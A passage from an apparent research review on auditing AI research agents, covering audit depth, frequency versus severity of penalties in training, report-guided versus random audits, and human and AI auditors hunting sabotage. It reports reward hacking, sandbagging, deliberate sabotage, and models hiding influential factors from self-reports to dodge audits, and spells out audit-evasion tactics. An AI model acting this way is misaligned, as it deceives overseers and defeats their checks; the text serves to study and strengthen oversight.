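Sometimes the developer needs to know whether one particular run is sound, for instance because a decision to release a model depends on it. Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude certifying single programs from their analysis, because an accurate average reveals little about any one program. In this case the developer doesn't have to trade depth against the number of audits, and the right depth depends on how much risk the developer will accept.

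Say that 10% of such runs have a serious flaw, and ignore false alarms. If experts find nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c)+0.9}$$

After 1.27 hours, the best depth for deterrence, that chance is still 5.6%. Reducing it to 1% takes 4.8 hours after set-up, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 9.4 hours. On the exponential curve, each tenfold reduction takes about 4.6 more hours.

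If experts have blind spots, several experts can catch more flaws than one expert working the same total hours. Without blind spots, the catch rate on the exponential curve is the same whether one person works for eight hours or four people work independently for two hours each, as *Delegation and Verification Under AI* shows for repeated rounds of checking. Suppose instead that each expert recognises a random 60% of the kinds of flaw and searches for those at the usual rate. One expert working for eight hours catches 59% of flaws, and a clean verdict leaves a 4.4% chance that the run is flawed. Four experts working independently for two hours each catch 85%, which lowers that chance to 1.6%. The extra set-up takes only an hour and a half.

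Studies of rating, where the problem is disagreement rather than missed flaws, also find value in repeated judgments of the same item. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used a panel of nine AI judges, adding a third judge made rankings more stable than doubling the number of items did, and the best plan used more judges as the budget grew. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) likewise finds that collecting more human responses per item can be an efficient way to get a statistically significant result. However, a second expert on the same run has to repeat the set-up work, and usually adds less deterrence than an audit of a new run.

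Time for certification comes out of the same 200 hours. If the developer wanted to certify ten important runs to a 1% risk each, using one expert per run would take about 53 hours in total. The remaining 147 hours would give the other 990 runs a detection probability of 3.9% at the best depth, down from 5.3%, and the penalty needed to deter shortcuts in them would rise from 18 to 24 times the gain.

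## Experiments on models: whether audits change what they do

In theory, a developer can make up for rare audits with larger penalties. This assumes an agent that weighs average gains against average losses, which language models may not do. Three experiments from 2026 tested how models respond to audits.

### Frequent fines and severe fines

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores each answer as a stand-in for human judgement. Training teaches the model whatever raises the score, even if the answers don't improve. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) deliberately used a weak reward model that couldn't check facts and gave higher scores to confident detail. They used it to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters, very small by current standards. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, the trained model invented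 details 97% of the time, up from 83% before the training. They estimated that 41% of its gain in score had no matching gain in quality.

Their measure of quality was the average score from two larger and better reward models. In the audit experiments, each answer had a probability *p* of an audit. An unaudited answer earned the flawed score $z_p$. An audited answer earned

$$R=z_g-F\,\max(0,\;z_p-z_g-\tau)$$

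where $z_g$ is the better score, *F* sets the size of the fine and τ is a tolerance. An audit therefore takes away the unearned part of the score, $z_p-z_g$, and adds a fine if that part exceeds the tolerance. Wang and colleagues set τ so that 90% of the model's answers fell below it before the training.

They then compared three schemes in which *p* × *F* = 1: auditing 2% of answers with *F* = 50, 5% with *F* = 20, and 20% with *F* = 5. Suppose an answer has a flawed score of 2.0 and a better score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 1.0. The unearned part is 1.5, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. The fine is 25 in the 2% scheme, 10 in the 5% scheme and 2.5 in the 20% scheme, so the average fine is 0.5 in all three. Becker's model predicts all three deter equally.

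The table gives the results after 600 training steps of 512 answers each. The win rate is how often two AI judges preferred the trained model's answer to the one it gave before training.

| Scheme | *F* | Answers audited | Win rate | Share of score gain that is unearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 0 | 0.666 | 41% |
| Random, 2% | 50 | 6,100 | 0.672 | 20% |
| Random, 5% | 20 | 15,400 | 0.709 | 21% |
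| Random, 20% | 5 | 61,400 | 0.714 | 11% |
| Random, 5%, no fine | 0 | 15,400 | 0.680 | 37% |
| Targeted | 20 | 25,200 | 0.731 | 5% |
| Better score for every answer | 0 | 307,200 | 0.757 | below zero |

Among the three schemes with equal average fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare audits with large fines did barely better than no audits (0.672 against 0.666). Most of the improvement came from raising the audit probability from 2% to 5%. Raising it from 5% to 20% required four times as many audits and added only 0.005 to the win rate.

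The severe fines cut the unearned share of the model's gain from 41% to 20%, but the judges rated its answers hardly any better.

### Why severity did not replace frequency

Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise in training. Each step contained 512 answers, so the 2% scheme audited about ten of them. Early in training, about a tenth of answers exceeded the tolerance, so the 2% scheme imposed only about one very large fine per step, while the 20% scheme imposed about ten smaller ones. If the average fine for an answer over the tolerance is 1, the variance of the fine is (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the audit rate. The variance is therefore 49 at an audit rate of 2% and 4 at 20%.

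The training method makes this worse. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, and training compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Suppose all eight have the same fault as the answer in the example above, and the 2% scheme audits one of them. That answer gets a reward of −24.5, while the others get 2.0. Its comparison score is therefore −26.5, and each of the others scores +3.8. The effects of these scores on the shared fault cancel out, so the model mainly learns to avoid whatever incidental wording set the penalized answer apart. In the 20% scheme, one penalty would give scores of −4.0 and +0.6, which do less damage. In the actual training, the lowest comparison scores were −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none.

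Wang and colleagues left out the normalising step that can cancel a larger penalty, so the severe penalties were applied to the model at full size, but they still did little good. A developer who uses rare audits in training may therefore have to choose between a method that cancels severe penalties and one in which they act as noise.

This result limits the scope of Becker's prediction more than it refutes it. Becker's offender compares averages, but training adjusts a model slightly after each batch, based on the few fines in that batch. Larger batches or smaller steps would average out more of the noise and might make the three schemes' results more similar, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that. An agent that reasons about its chances before acting might also behave more like Becker's offender.

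The design also did not quite equalize the average punishment across schemes. An audit removes the unearned score as well as imposing the fine, and frequent audits remove it more often. In the example, the average total loss is 0.53 in the 2% scheme, 0.58 in the 5% scheme and 0.80 in the 20% scheme. Becker's model would therefore predict somewhat more deterrence at 20%.

To measure the effect of removing unearned scores alone, Wang and colleagues ran the 5% scheme without fines. The win rate rose by 0.014, compared with 0.043 with fines, so fines accounted for most of the gain at 5%. The researchers did not run the 20% scheme without fines. Audits there replaced four times as many flawed scores, and if the effect of replacing them grew in proportion, it would account for the whole gain. The evidence that fines work is therefore stronger at 5% than at 20%.

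For the developer with 1,000 runs, the comparison between the 2% and 5% schemes matters most. Audits at the best depth, with a 5.3% chance of detection and a penalty of 18 times the gain, resemble the 5% scheme, which worked fairly well. Eight-hour audits, with a 2.3% chance of detection and a penalty of 42 times the gain, resemble the 2% scheme, which hardly worked. If research agents learn from penalties as this small model did, very deep audits are even less suitable for deterrence than the formulas imply.

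In shorter pilots, larger average fines also closed more of the gap between training without audits and training on the better score alone. An average fine of 0.1 closed 17% of the gap, 0.3 closed 20%, and 1.0 closed 44%.

### Random and targeted audits as incentives

Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted scheme that audited an answer whenever the flawed reward model scored it much higher than a second weak reward model did. They set the threshold so that the scheme would select 5% of the answers the model gave before the training.

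Random audits at 5% raised the win rate by 0.0028 per thousand audits, and targeted audits raised it by 0.0026. This comparison slightly favours random audits at 5%, because there were fewer of them and the earliest audits help most. Targeted audits reached a higher win rate than random audits at 20%, with less than half as many audits. But their lead over random audits at 5% was 0.023, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.053, so chance could explain it.

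Unlike random auditing, the targeted scheme did not let the developer set the number of audits in advance. As training changed the model, the two weak reward models disagreed more often, so the scheme audited 8.2% of answers instead of 5%. With the same drift, a developer who planned 100 two-hour audits would need 328 hours instead of 200.

A fixed threshold also lets a model avoid audits by staying just below it. Economists look for such evasion in tax data by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just under a threshold. Wang and colleagues applied the same test to the gap between the two weak reward models' scores. Under targeted audits, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below the threshold, compared with 0.1% more under random audits. The interval for the difference ran from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so the evidence is weak. The audit rate also rose during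 training, so the model wasn't avoiding audits on a large scale.

This threshold was hard to exploit because the model never saw the second reward model's scores or learned what triggered an audit. An agent that knows the rule, or writes the report the rule depends on, can avoid audits much more easily.

### When the audit follows the agent's own report

An auditor with little time will naturally start with what the agent reports as important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that auditing this way gives the agent a reason to leave things out of its report.

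Models answered a question and then rated how much each part of the question, or factor, had influenced the answer. A program checked each factor by changing it several times and counting how often the answer changed. In one question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well, and the model had to say who was good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose John and rated the candidates' gender and qualifications as having no influence, but its answer changed when the program altered either one.

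For factor *j*, let $d_j$ be its true influence (the chance that changing it changes the answer), $w_j$ the influence the model reports, and $p_j$ the probability of an audit. If an audit makes *n* changes and the model loses the squared difference between its rating and the measured influence, its average loss from that factor is

$$p_j\left[(w_j-d_j)^2+\frac{d_j(1-d_j)}{n}\right]$$

The last term is measurement noise. It costs an honest model something too, much as a false alarm does.

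If $p_j$ is fixed, the model does best by reporting $w_j=d_j$. But if the auditor divides *k* audits in proportion to reported influence, so that $p_j=k\,w_j/\sum_l w_l$, a factor rated zero gets no audit and adds no penalty.

In an example with five factors, two change the answer 90% of the time and the others never do. With one audit of three changes, an honest report loses 0.030 on average, while a report that rates every factor zero loses nothing because it triggers no audit under this rule.

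A human auditor would be suspicious of a report that rated every factor zero. The model could avoid this suspicion by rating one irrelevant factor 0.01 and everything else zero. The audit would then go to the irrelevant factor, and the model would lose only 0.0001. A research agent could do something similar by discussing a harmless limitation at length and leaving out the choice that decided the result.

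Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem. If the bonus is *B*, the model gains from rating an irrelevant factor anywhere between zero and √*B*. A developer who rewarded agents for every limitation they disclosed might likewise get long lists of trivial ones.

### How a floor of random audits repairs the incentive

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to set aside a share α of the audits and spread it evenly over all *m* factors, whatever the report says:

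$$p_j=\alpha\,\frac{k}{m}+(1-\alpha)\,k\,\frac{w_j}{\sum_l w_l}$$

In the example with five factors, a floor of 10% lowers the honest report's loss slightly, to 0.028, and raises the all-zero report's loss from zero to 0.034. Honesty is now better, with no increase in the number of audits. In general, the honest report beats the all-zero one when

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{1+B^*},\qquad B^*=\frac{\sum_j d_j\,\sum_j d_j^2}{m\sum_j d_j v_j},\qquad v_j=\frac{d_j(1-d_j)}{n}$$

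The example's 8.5% threshold depends heavily on how noisy the audits are. If the two factors change the answer only half the time, the floor has to exceed 45%, because an honest report then loses much more to noise. Making ten changes per audit instead of three lowers the threshold to 20%. So a 10% floor isn't a general rule, and an auditor who makes more mistakes should choose more of the checks at random.

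The proof compares honesty only with rating everything zero. To test other distortions, Zhang and colleagues had a program find the most profitable report for 4,000 combinations of model and question. When the report determined what was audited, the program wrongly rated 36.9% of factors as zero. The other 63.1% probably had no influence, since the program inflated exactly that share when a bonus was available. If so, it rated every influential factor as zero. It reported every factor truthfully under fully random audits and about 98% of them under a 10% floor. The floor worked equally well with two other scoring formulas.

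### Whether models work out the incentive

Zhang and colleagues next gave the choice to five commercial models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model picked from a list of reports that included the honest one, one that rated everything zero and one that rated everything high. In the prompt, the researchers explained how the auditor would choose factors and told the model to maximise its expected reward.

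In one version, the prompt listed the expected reward beside each report and told the model to pick the report with the highest. The models nearly always rated everything zero when audits depended on the report, and reported honestly when audits were random. This shows little more than that the models can find the largest number in a list and will give a false report when told to.

In the other version, the prompt left out the rewards, so the models had to work them out. The prompt still specified that factors rated zero would almost never be audited. The models chose the honest report much less often and adapted far less to the audit rule.

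The models also played repeated rounds in which they saw their past scores. When audits followed the report, they hid more factors and their ratings were less accurate. The effect was clearest in the two strongest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it appeared early in a 20-round game and lasted. This is some reason to expect stronger agents to exploit a bad audit rule more readily, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

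The floor is useful even if agents never exploit the rule. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given no incentive to hide the role of gender in the question about Helen and John, and may have been wrong about its own reasoning. Audits guided by its report would still have missed the error.

The developer faces the same problem within each audit and when choosing which runs to audit. An expert who has two hours for a run and uses the agent's own account of what mattered to decide what to read could spend 12 minutes of that time on parts of the trace that software picks at random, or longer if the checks are unreliable. When choosing runs, the developer shouldn't rely on agents to report their own problems, because an agent could then avoid audits by reporting none.

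This is compatible with the finding by Das and colleagues that an auditor should check claimed breakthroughs more often than null results. An agent earns more by claiming a breakthrough, so it has a reason to make the claim despite the extra audits. It usually earns nothing by admitting a weakness, so if the admission also attracts an audit, the agent is better off not making it.

### Training a solver against an auditor

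Agarwal and colleagues tested their solver-auditor game on programming problems, using two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. The solver wrote a program or abstained. For each program, the auditor could write one test meant to expose a bug, or stay silent. The researchers ran the program against the benchmark's own tests to see who was right, and called every program that failed them a hallucination.

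A controller chose the rewards for both models from eight tables and could switch tables after every 150 training steps, for 80 rounds. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three baselines with the same number of training steps. One trained the solver alone. The other two trained both models with fixed rewards, one using only 0 and 1 and the other using the controller's default table. The rewards in the last row of the table below are averages over the 80 rounds.

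| Training | Reward for abstaining | Reward for an uncaught failure | Reward for a caught failure | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | 0 | 0 | – | 62.2% |
| Both models, rewards of 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.8% |
| Both models, default rewards | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 59.8% |
| Both models, changing rewards | 0.17 | 0.02 | −1.0 | 28.6% |

The rate before training was 61.9%, so only the changing rewards made much difference. The final rate of 28.6% is 52% below that of the best baseline. On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% below the 84.00% for the baseline with rewards of 0 or 1.

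The solver achieved this largely by abstaining more. That can be an improvement, since an honest "I can't solve this" saves a reviewer's time, but it is easy to overdo. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for abstaining, it abstained on 97.5% of the problems. Its hallucination rate fell to 1%, but it solved only 1.5% of the problems.

They therefore checked whether the main solver abstained on the right problems by forcing it to answer every one. On LiveCodeBench, it failed 99% of the problems on which it would have abstained, compared with 85% of all problems, so it did tend to abstain where it would have failed. But the original model also failed about 85% of all problems, which suggests that the training made the solver more cautious but no better at programming on this benchmark. These figures imply that the solver abstained on about 30% of problems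 and that about 80% of the programs it submitted were wrong. It also solved fewer problems overall than the baseline with rewards of 0 or 1.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from auditing. With rewards of 0 or 1, a failure earned the solver the same as abstaining, so it lost nothing by guessing. With the default rewards, the solver lost reward only when a failure was caught, but by round 46 the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time, and hallucinations remained near 60%. This is the experiment's best evidence that a threat of audits has no effect once the audits stop.

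With the changing rewards, the average reward was higher for abstaining than for an uncaught failure, so the solver had some reason to abstain even without an auditor. The controller also used the eight tables almost equally often, between 8 and 11 times each. A fixed rotation, or one table with the average rewards, might have worked as well, but Agarwal and colleagues tried neither. They ran each version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

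Elad Hazan, one of the researchers, wrote a post about this work called *alignment as equilibrium design*. One reader of the post similarly asked why anyone should expect the baselines to be strong. The reader also objected that the method needs a reliable way to check answers, while the hard problem is getting good behaviour where nobody can check. Programming problems come with tests that settle whether a program works, but for most research runs the nearest equivalent is an expert's audit, which takes hours and still misses flaws.

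One result is encouraging for a developer whose checkers are weaker than its agents. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the auditor with a model of 3 billion parameters, training still reached an overall value of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for a matched pair of the larger models. On this scale, a correct answer that passes counts as 1 and an uncaught failure as −1. These experiments did not include the hidden random reviews that Agarwal and colleagues propose.

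### From short answers to research runs

In all three experiments, programs did the auditing, and each task required only one short answer from a model. Nobody has yet run a comparable test with long research runs and human auditors, and the number of audits needed would be a serious obstacle. Wang and colleagues' 5% scheme used about 15,400 audits to train one small model. At 100 audits a month, human experts would need almost 13 years to do that many.

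An AI judge could supply enough verdicts, but the model would also be trained on the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues treated their better score as correct, so they never penalized an honest answer by mistake. The AI judge that Luo and colleagues tested flagged 30% of sound projects even when it could read the logs and code. Severe penalties based on such verdicts would often push a model away from good work, and frequent, mild ones would do less damage per mistake.

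Longer work makes the training problem harder. Wang and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, a few pages of text, so each fine applied to a small amount of work. A research run may involve thousands of decisions, and a single verdict at the end doesn't show which of them to change. A model would probably learn more from an audit that identifies the faulty step than from one that only passes or fails the run.

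Agents might also respond to audits without any training, if they know about the audits and care about the result. The developer could test this by telling the agents in 500 of the 1,000 runs that one run in ten will be audited, saying nothing in the other 500, and auditing 50 from each group. If the warning cut the flaw rate from 15% to 5%, and audits had a catch rate of 0.6 and no false alarms, the developer would need about 240 audits per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. Those audits would take almost five months of the full verification budget, but they would also measure the flaw rate in each group.

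## Experiments on auditors: what a time-limited audit finds

The running example assumes a catch rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The closest measurement for whole research runs comes from Shenoy and colleagues, who timed people as they looked for sabotage, meaning deliberate flaws that change a project's main conclusion. Their auditors flagged 55% of the sabotaged runs, close to the assumed catch rate, but also flagged 35% of the honest ones.

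### What 104 timed audits found

A human researcher, standing in for a future AI agent, produced 10 honest runs and 12 sabotaged ones on small AI safety questions. Twenty-five people with varying experience then did 104 audits, three to six per run. Auditors knew that each run had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had the final report, the code, the logs and, in most cases, two audits written by the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. They could consult other models and run experiments with no limit on computing costs. Each audit allowed 90 minutes of active work. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, the auditor wrote down a probability of sabotage and five specific guesses about what was wrong.

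Shenoy and colleagues summarise the probabilities with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of a sabotaged run gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen audit of an honest run, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two sabotaged runs receive 70% and 40%, and two honest runs receive 50% and 30%, the sabotaged run has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

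The auditors' scores of 0.51, 0.56 and 0.59 after 30, 60 and 90 minutes are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.37 to 0.77 for the final score and −0.13 to 0.24 for the improvement between 30 and 90 minutes. So the experiment doesn't establish that the auditors did better than guessing, or that the extra hour helped. On average, their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

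The measured catch rate depends on what counts as a catch. The table covers the 55 audits of sabotaged runs. A major flaw is one that would seriously distort the main conclusion if left uncorrected.

| What counts as a catch | Audits | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor puts sabotage above 50% | 30 | 55% |
| Auditor identifies a major flaw at least partly | 23 | 42% |
| Auditor fully identifies a major flaw | 17 | 31% |
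| Auditor fully identifies every major flaw | 8 | 15% |

Most sabotaged runs contained several flaws, which gave the auditors 155 chances to identify one. They fully identified the flaw in 17% of these, meaning their proposed fix would have solved the problem. They partly identified it in 9% and missed it in 74%. Of the 33 planted flaws, 16 were not even partly identified by any human auditor.

In 200 hours, the developer's experts could do 133 audits of this length, or fewer if the hours also had to cover writing up their findings. If a penalty required a full diagnosis of at least one major flaw, the detection probability would be 0.133 × 0.31 = 4.1%. The penalty would then have to be 23 times the gain from a shortcut, even if no honest run was penalised.

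These rates come from one skilled person who was trying not to get caught, so experts may catch more of the ordinary shortcuts that agents take. The auditors learned the right answer after each audit, but their later audits were no better than their earlier ones. Those who reported more research experience did not clearly do better either. Both comparisons involve too few people to show whether training or experience helps.

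People did somewhat better in an earlier 2026 benchmark that Shenoy and colleagues cite. It contained nine machine-learning codebases, each with an honest version and one or two sabotaged ones. With two hours and AI help, human auditors reached an AUROC of 0.68, and the best AI model reached 0.77. The task was narrower, because the code came from existing papers and auditors could compare it with the paper's stated method. The human auditors struggled partly because some were much more suspicious than others. If one person's 60% means the same as another's 30%, pooling their answers puts runs in the wrong order even when each person ranks their own runs well. A developer could reduce this problem by giving every auditor a few runs with known answers and adjusting for how suspicious each auditor is.

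### More time on a run, or more people

The auditors had made 22 full identifications after 30 minutes, 27 after 60 and still 27 after 90. They also abandoned some correct diagnoses, and only 13 of the first 22 were still complete in the final reports. With so little gain from extra time, the best-depth formula would give an audit length of half an hour or less, probably in part because the AI audits had shortened the set-up. But after half an hour, the auditors couldn't tell sabotaged runs from honest ones at all. Short audits may therefore find faults worth repairing without showing which runs deserve a penalty.

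Several people working separately for half an hour each found more flaws than one person working for the same total time. The scores below are for major flaws, with half credit for partly identified flaws. The last two columns apply these scores to the developer's 1,000 runs and 200 hours.

| Time spent on each run | Score on major flaws | Runs audited | Share of all major flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
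| One person, 30 minutes | 20.9% | 400 | 8.4% |
| One person, 60 minutes | 18.4% | 200 | 3.7% |
| Two people, 30 minutes each | 31.6% | 200 | 6.3% |
| One person, 90 minutes | 25.2% | 133 | 3.4% |
| Three people, 30 minutes each | 39.0% | 133 | 5.2% |

Adding a second auditor to the same run was more useful than a longer audit, but less useful than auditing another run. The second auditor raised the score on a run from 20.9% to 31.6%. This gain of 10.7 points is smaller than the 20.9% that the same half hour would score on a new run, because two people often find the same flaw. The developer should therefore send the second auditor to a new run, unless it is certifying one important run.

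The advantage of pairs over longer audits is less certain than it looks. Shenoy and colleagues calculated it afterwards from the half-hour reports and did not randomly assign people to short or long audits. Everyone expected to have 90 minutes and might have worked differently with only 30. The comparison also leaves out writing time, which could be up to 45 minutes per report. With the full 45 minutes, two half-hour audits would take two and a half hours in total, compared with an hour and three-quarters for one 60-minute audit.

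The most serious problem is that Shenoy and colleagues knew the right answers when they combined the reports, and gave each pair credit for the better of its two diagnoses. Each pair also made ten guesses, twice as many as one person. In the final reports on sabotaged runs, only about a quarter of the guesses matched a planted flaw. The auditors' confidence did little to distinguish the correct guesses (median 30%) from the rest (median 20%). In a real audit, someone would have to test about four guesses to find each correct one, and that time would come out of the same 200 hours.

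### Why most flagged runs would be honest

Half of the runs in the experiment were sabotaged, but a developer would probably face a much lower rate. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged run really is sabotaged. If *r* is now the share of runs with sabotage, then

$$P(\text{sabotaged}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{rc}{rc+(1-r)f}$$

Suppose 1% of runs are sabotaged and experts flag every run they consider more likely sabotaged than not. At the measured rates, they would flag 54.5% of sabotaged runs and 34.7% of the rest. The share of audited runs that are both sabotaged and flagged would be 0.01 × 0.545 = 0.0055, and the share flagged overall would be 0.0055 + 0.99 × 0.347 = 0.349, so only 1.6% of flagged runs would be sabotaged. In 133 audits a month, the experts would flag about 46 runs, and would flag a sabotaged one about three times every four months.

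Changing how suspicious an auditor must be before flagging a run doesn't solve the problem.

| Probability needed for a flag | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that are correct if 1% are sabotaged | Flags that are correct if 10% are sabotaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 54% | 51% | 31% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% | 1.1% | 11% |

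At a threshold of 90%, the auditors flagged two of the 55 sabotaged assignments and none of the 49 honest ones. But by the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%, which is higher than the 4% catch rate at that threshold. If 1% of runs are sabotaged and auditors catch 55% of those, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about one in 180 for half of all flags to be correct.

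These figures are illustrative. Auditors who expected 1% sabotage instead of 50% would presumably raise fewer flags. Some of the false alarms may also have pointed to real mistakes, because the honest runs were genuine attempts whose results had not been checked. Flagging such mistakes is a problem if the developer wants to penalise deliberate shortcuts, but less of one if it only wants to find flawed work.

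A developer therefore shouldn't penalise an agent on one auditor's suspicion alone. With 133 audits and a penalty for every flag, the penalty would have to be 35 times the gain from a shortcut to deter shortcuts, compared with 13 times if there were no false alarms. If the true catch and false-alarm rates are equal, which the experiment can't rule out, no penalty would deter them. The flags would also be a poor training signal, because an audited run is only 1.6 times as likely to draw a penalty if it is sabotaged as if it is honest, compared with 12 times at the rates assumed in the running example.

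A second opinion helps only a little. Each independent flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by 0.545/0.347 = 1.57, so a second flag on the same run raises the chance that it is sabotaged from 1.6% to 2.4%. It would take 11 independent flags in a row to pass 50%. These figures assume that auditors don't share false alarms, but an odd-looking, harmless choice is likely to worry several of them.

The developer could instead treat a flag as a reason to look further and penalize only flaws that someone has demonstrated, for example by making the proposed correction and showing that the conclusion changes. If each follow-up took eight hours, then at the measured false-alarm rate the 200-hour budget would cover only about 47 first audits instead of 133. Reducing false alarms would therefore save more expert time than making the first audit slightly faster.

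Estimates of the sabotage rate are also less precise, because the correction for missed flaws and false alarms divides by *c* − *f*, which is only 0.20 here. If 10% of runs were sabotaged, the estimate from 133 audits would have a standard error of 21 percentage points, even if both error rates were known exactly.

### AI auditors compared with people

The strongest AI models probably identify flaws better than the human auditors did. Shenoy and colleagues gave nine models the same 22 runs, but the models did not get the Opus 4.8 audits and were not allowed to run experiments. The table shows results for the human auditors and the three strongest models, with every planted flaw weighted equally.

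| Auditor | AUROC | Full identification | Score with half credit for partial identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 25.8% | 32.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 31.8% | 37.1% |

The 95% interval for the difference between each of these models and the human auditors includes zero, narrowly for identification and more clearly for AUROC. Weaker models scored close to the human auditors or below them. The human auditors had AI help only from models released by June 1, 2026, before Astra and Fable 5.1 came out.

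On average, 90 minutes of expert work did not improve on the AI reports the experts started with. A single Opus 4.8 audit scored 27.9% on major flaws, while experts who had such audits to work from scored 25.2%. Taking the better diagnosis from the two Opus audits would have scored 38.2%, so in some cases the experts apparently passed over a correct diagnosis they had been given. But people did fully identify one flaw that every AI auditor missed.

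After one AI audit, a second AI audit may help more than an audit by a person. Two Fable 5.1 audits with different instructions together scored 55.9% on major flaws, compared with 52.0% for one Fable 5.1 audit plus one person and 37.9% for two people. These scores again assume that someone can pick out the correct diagnoses. Since AI audits use no expert hours, the developer could collect several for each sampled run and have experts test the proposed diagnoses.

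Running more AI audits finds more errors only if the audits differ from one another. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found nothing new. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should have asked for. The best system made 512 comments, and Litvak did not check whether those that didn't match a planted error were right, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

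An auditor may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks. In a test on scientific programming problems, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that the model that had written the code detected errors at a rate 46.9 percentage points lower than another AI auditor did. It also flagged 18% to 27% of the correct code. The two auditors may have differed in other ways, but a developer has good reason not to rely on copies of one model to audit each other. Using a variety of auditors doesn't remove every blind spot, though. Shenoy and colleagues reported five major flaws that no person or AI model identified even partly.

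AI auditors do much better when the question is narrower. *ReproBridge* (2026) had AI agents reproduce published machine-learning results, then asked two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, whether results with the right numbers were valid. Two people reviewed 818 outcomes for comparison. Codex caught 79.5% of the outcomes that the people judged invalid, and 88.6% of its flags were right. Claude caught 61.5%, and 85.7% of its flags were right.

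The evaluation group METR (2025) also found that AI monitors could detect certain kinds of misbehaviour in the transcripts of agents working on software and research problems. The best monitors had an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits the scoring instead of doing the task, and 0.91 for sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they caught 80% to 90% of cases. But if 1% of runs contained such behaviour, only about 15% of the flags would be correct. Such a monitor would help auditors choose which runs to examine, but its flags would not justify automatic penalties.

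Research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems safe even if they work against their developers, also assumes that close checks are scarce. For example, *Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (2026) reports results for an audit budget of about 1% of honest actions.

### What full records add

Better records can help an auditor more than extra time. In the journal version of their study, published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues report that their AI auditor classified 53.7% of projects correctly from the manuscript alone and 81.5% when it also had the logs and code. Their 2025 figures implied a smaller improvement, from about 52% to 74%.

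Half of the projects had a flaw, so the accuracy is the average of *c* and 1 − *f*, and *c* − *f* is twice the accuracy minus one. The records therefore raised *c* − *f* from 0.07 to 0.63. The timed audits give no evidence that another hour of reading would raise it as much. However, the auditor had specific rules for detecting each of five kinds of flaw, and an expert who doesn't know what to look for would probably gain less from the records.

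How the records are organised also matters. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves each query, its result and the state of the code at that point. They took 50 claims from the system's reports, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an AI auditor to find the altered ones. They scored it by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the auditor finds most of the altered claims and raises few false alarms. The auditor scored 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report.

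The same AI model did worse with the records of two other research systems, even though those records contained the evidence. One report had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits found the change, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value instead of stating it. Another report had dropped a warning that the same data was used to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the omission, because the evidence was scattered across several experiments. Well-organised records should also reduce the set-up time of human audits, although Queen and colleagues did not measure that.

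Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors that researchers had planted in an agent-written paper. Four had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the full records and an AI auditor that could search them. In the second group, 14 of the 33 reported problems matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the first. Reviewers in the second group found an average of 3.5 different planted errors each, compared with 0.25 in the first. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the AI auditor.

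Full records are most useful when the report contradicts them, because an auditor can settle the matter by looking up what happened. They help less when the agent did what it reported but chose an unsuitable experiment. To judge such a run, an expert needs to know what a better experiment would have looked like, and may have to run it. The auditors in the study by Shenoy and colleagues had nearly complete records of every run and still did little better than guessing.

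## Observation: flaws in real agent research and how they are checked

How many audits a developer needs depends on how common flaws are. If half of all runs are flawed and the catch rate is 0.6, nine random audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one flawed run. If one run in 100 is flawed, the developer needs 498 audits for the same chance. Studies of agents doing research report flaw rates from about a third to more than four-fifths, but their tasks and standards differ so much that a developer can't simply adopt any of these rates.

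### How often agents' research is flawed

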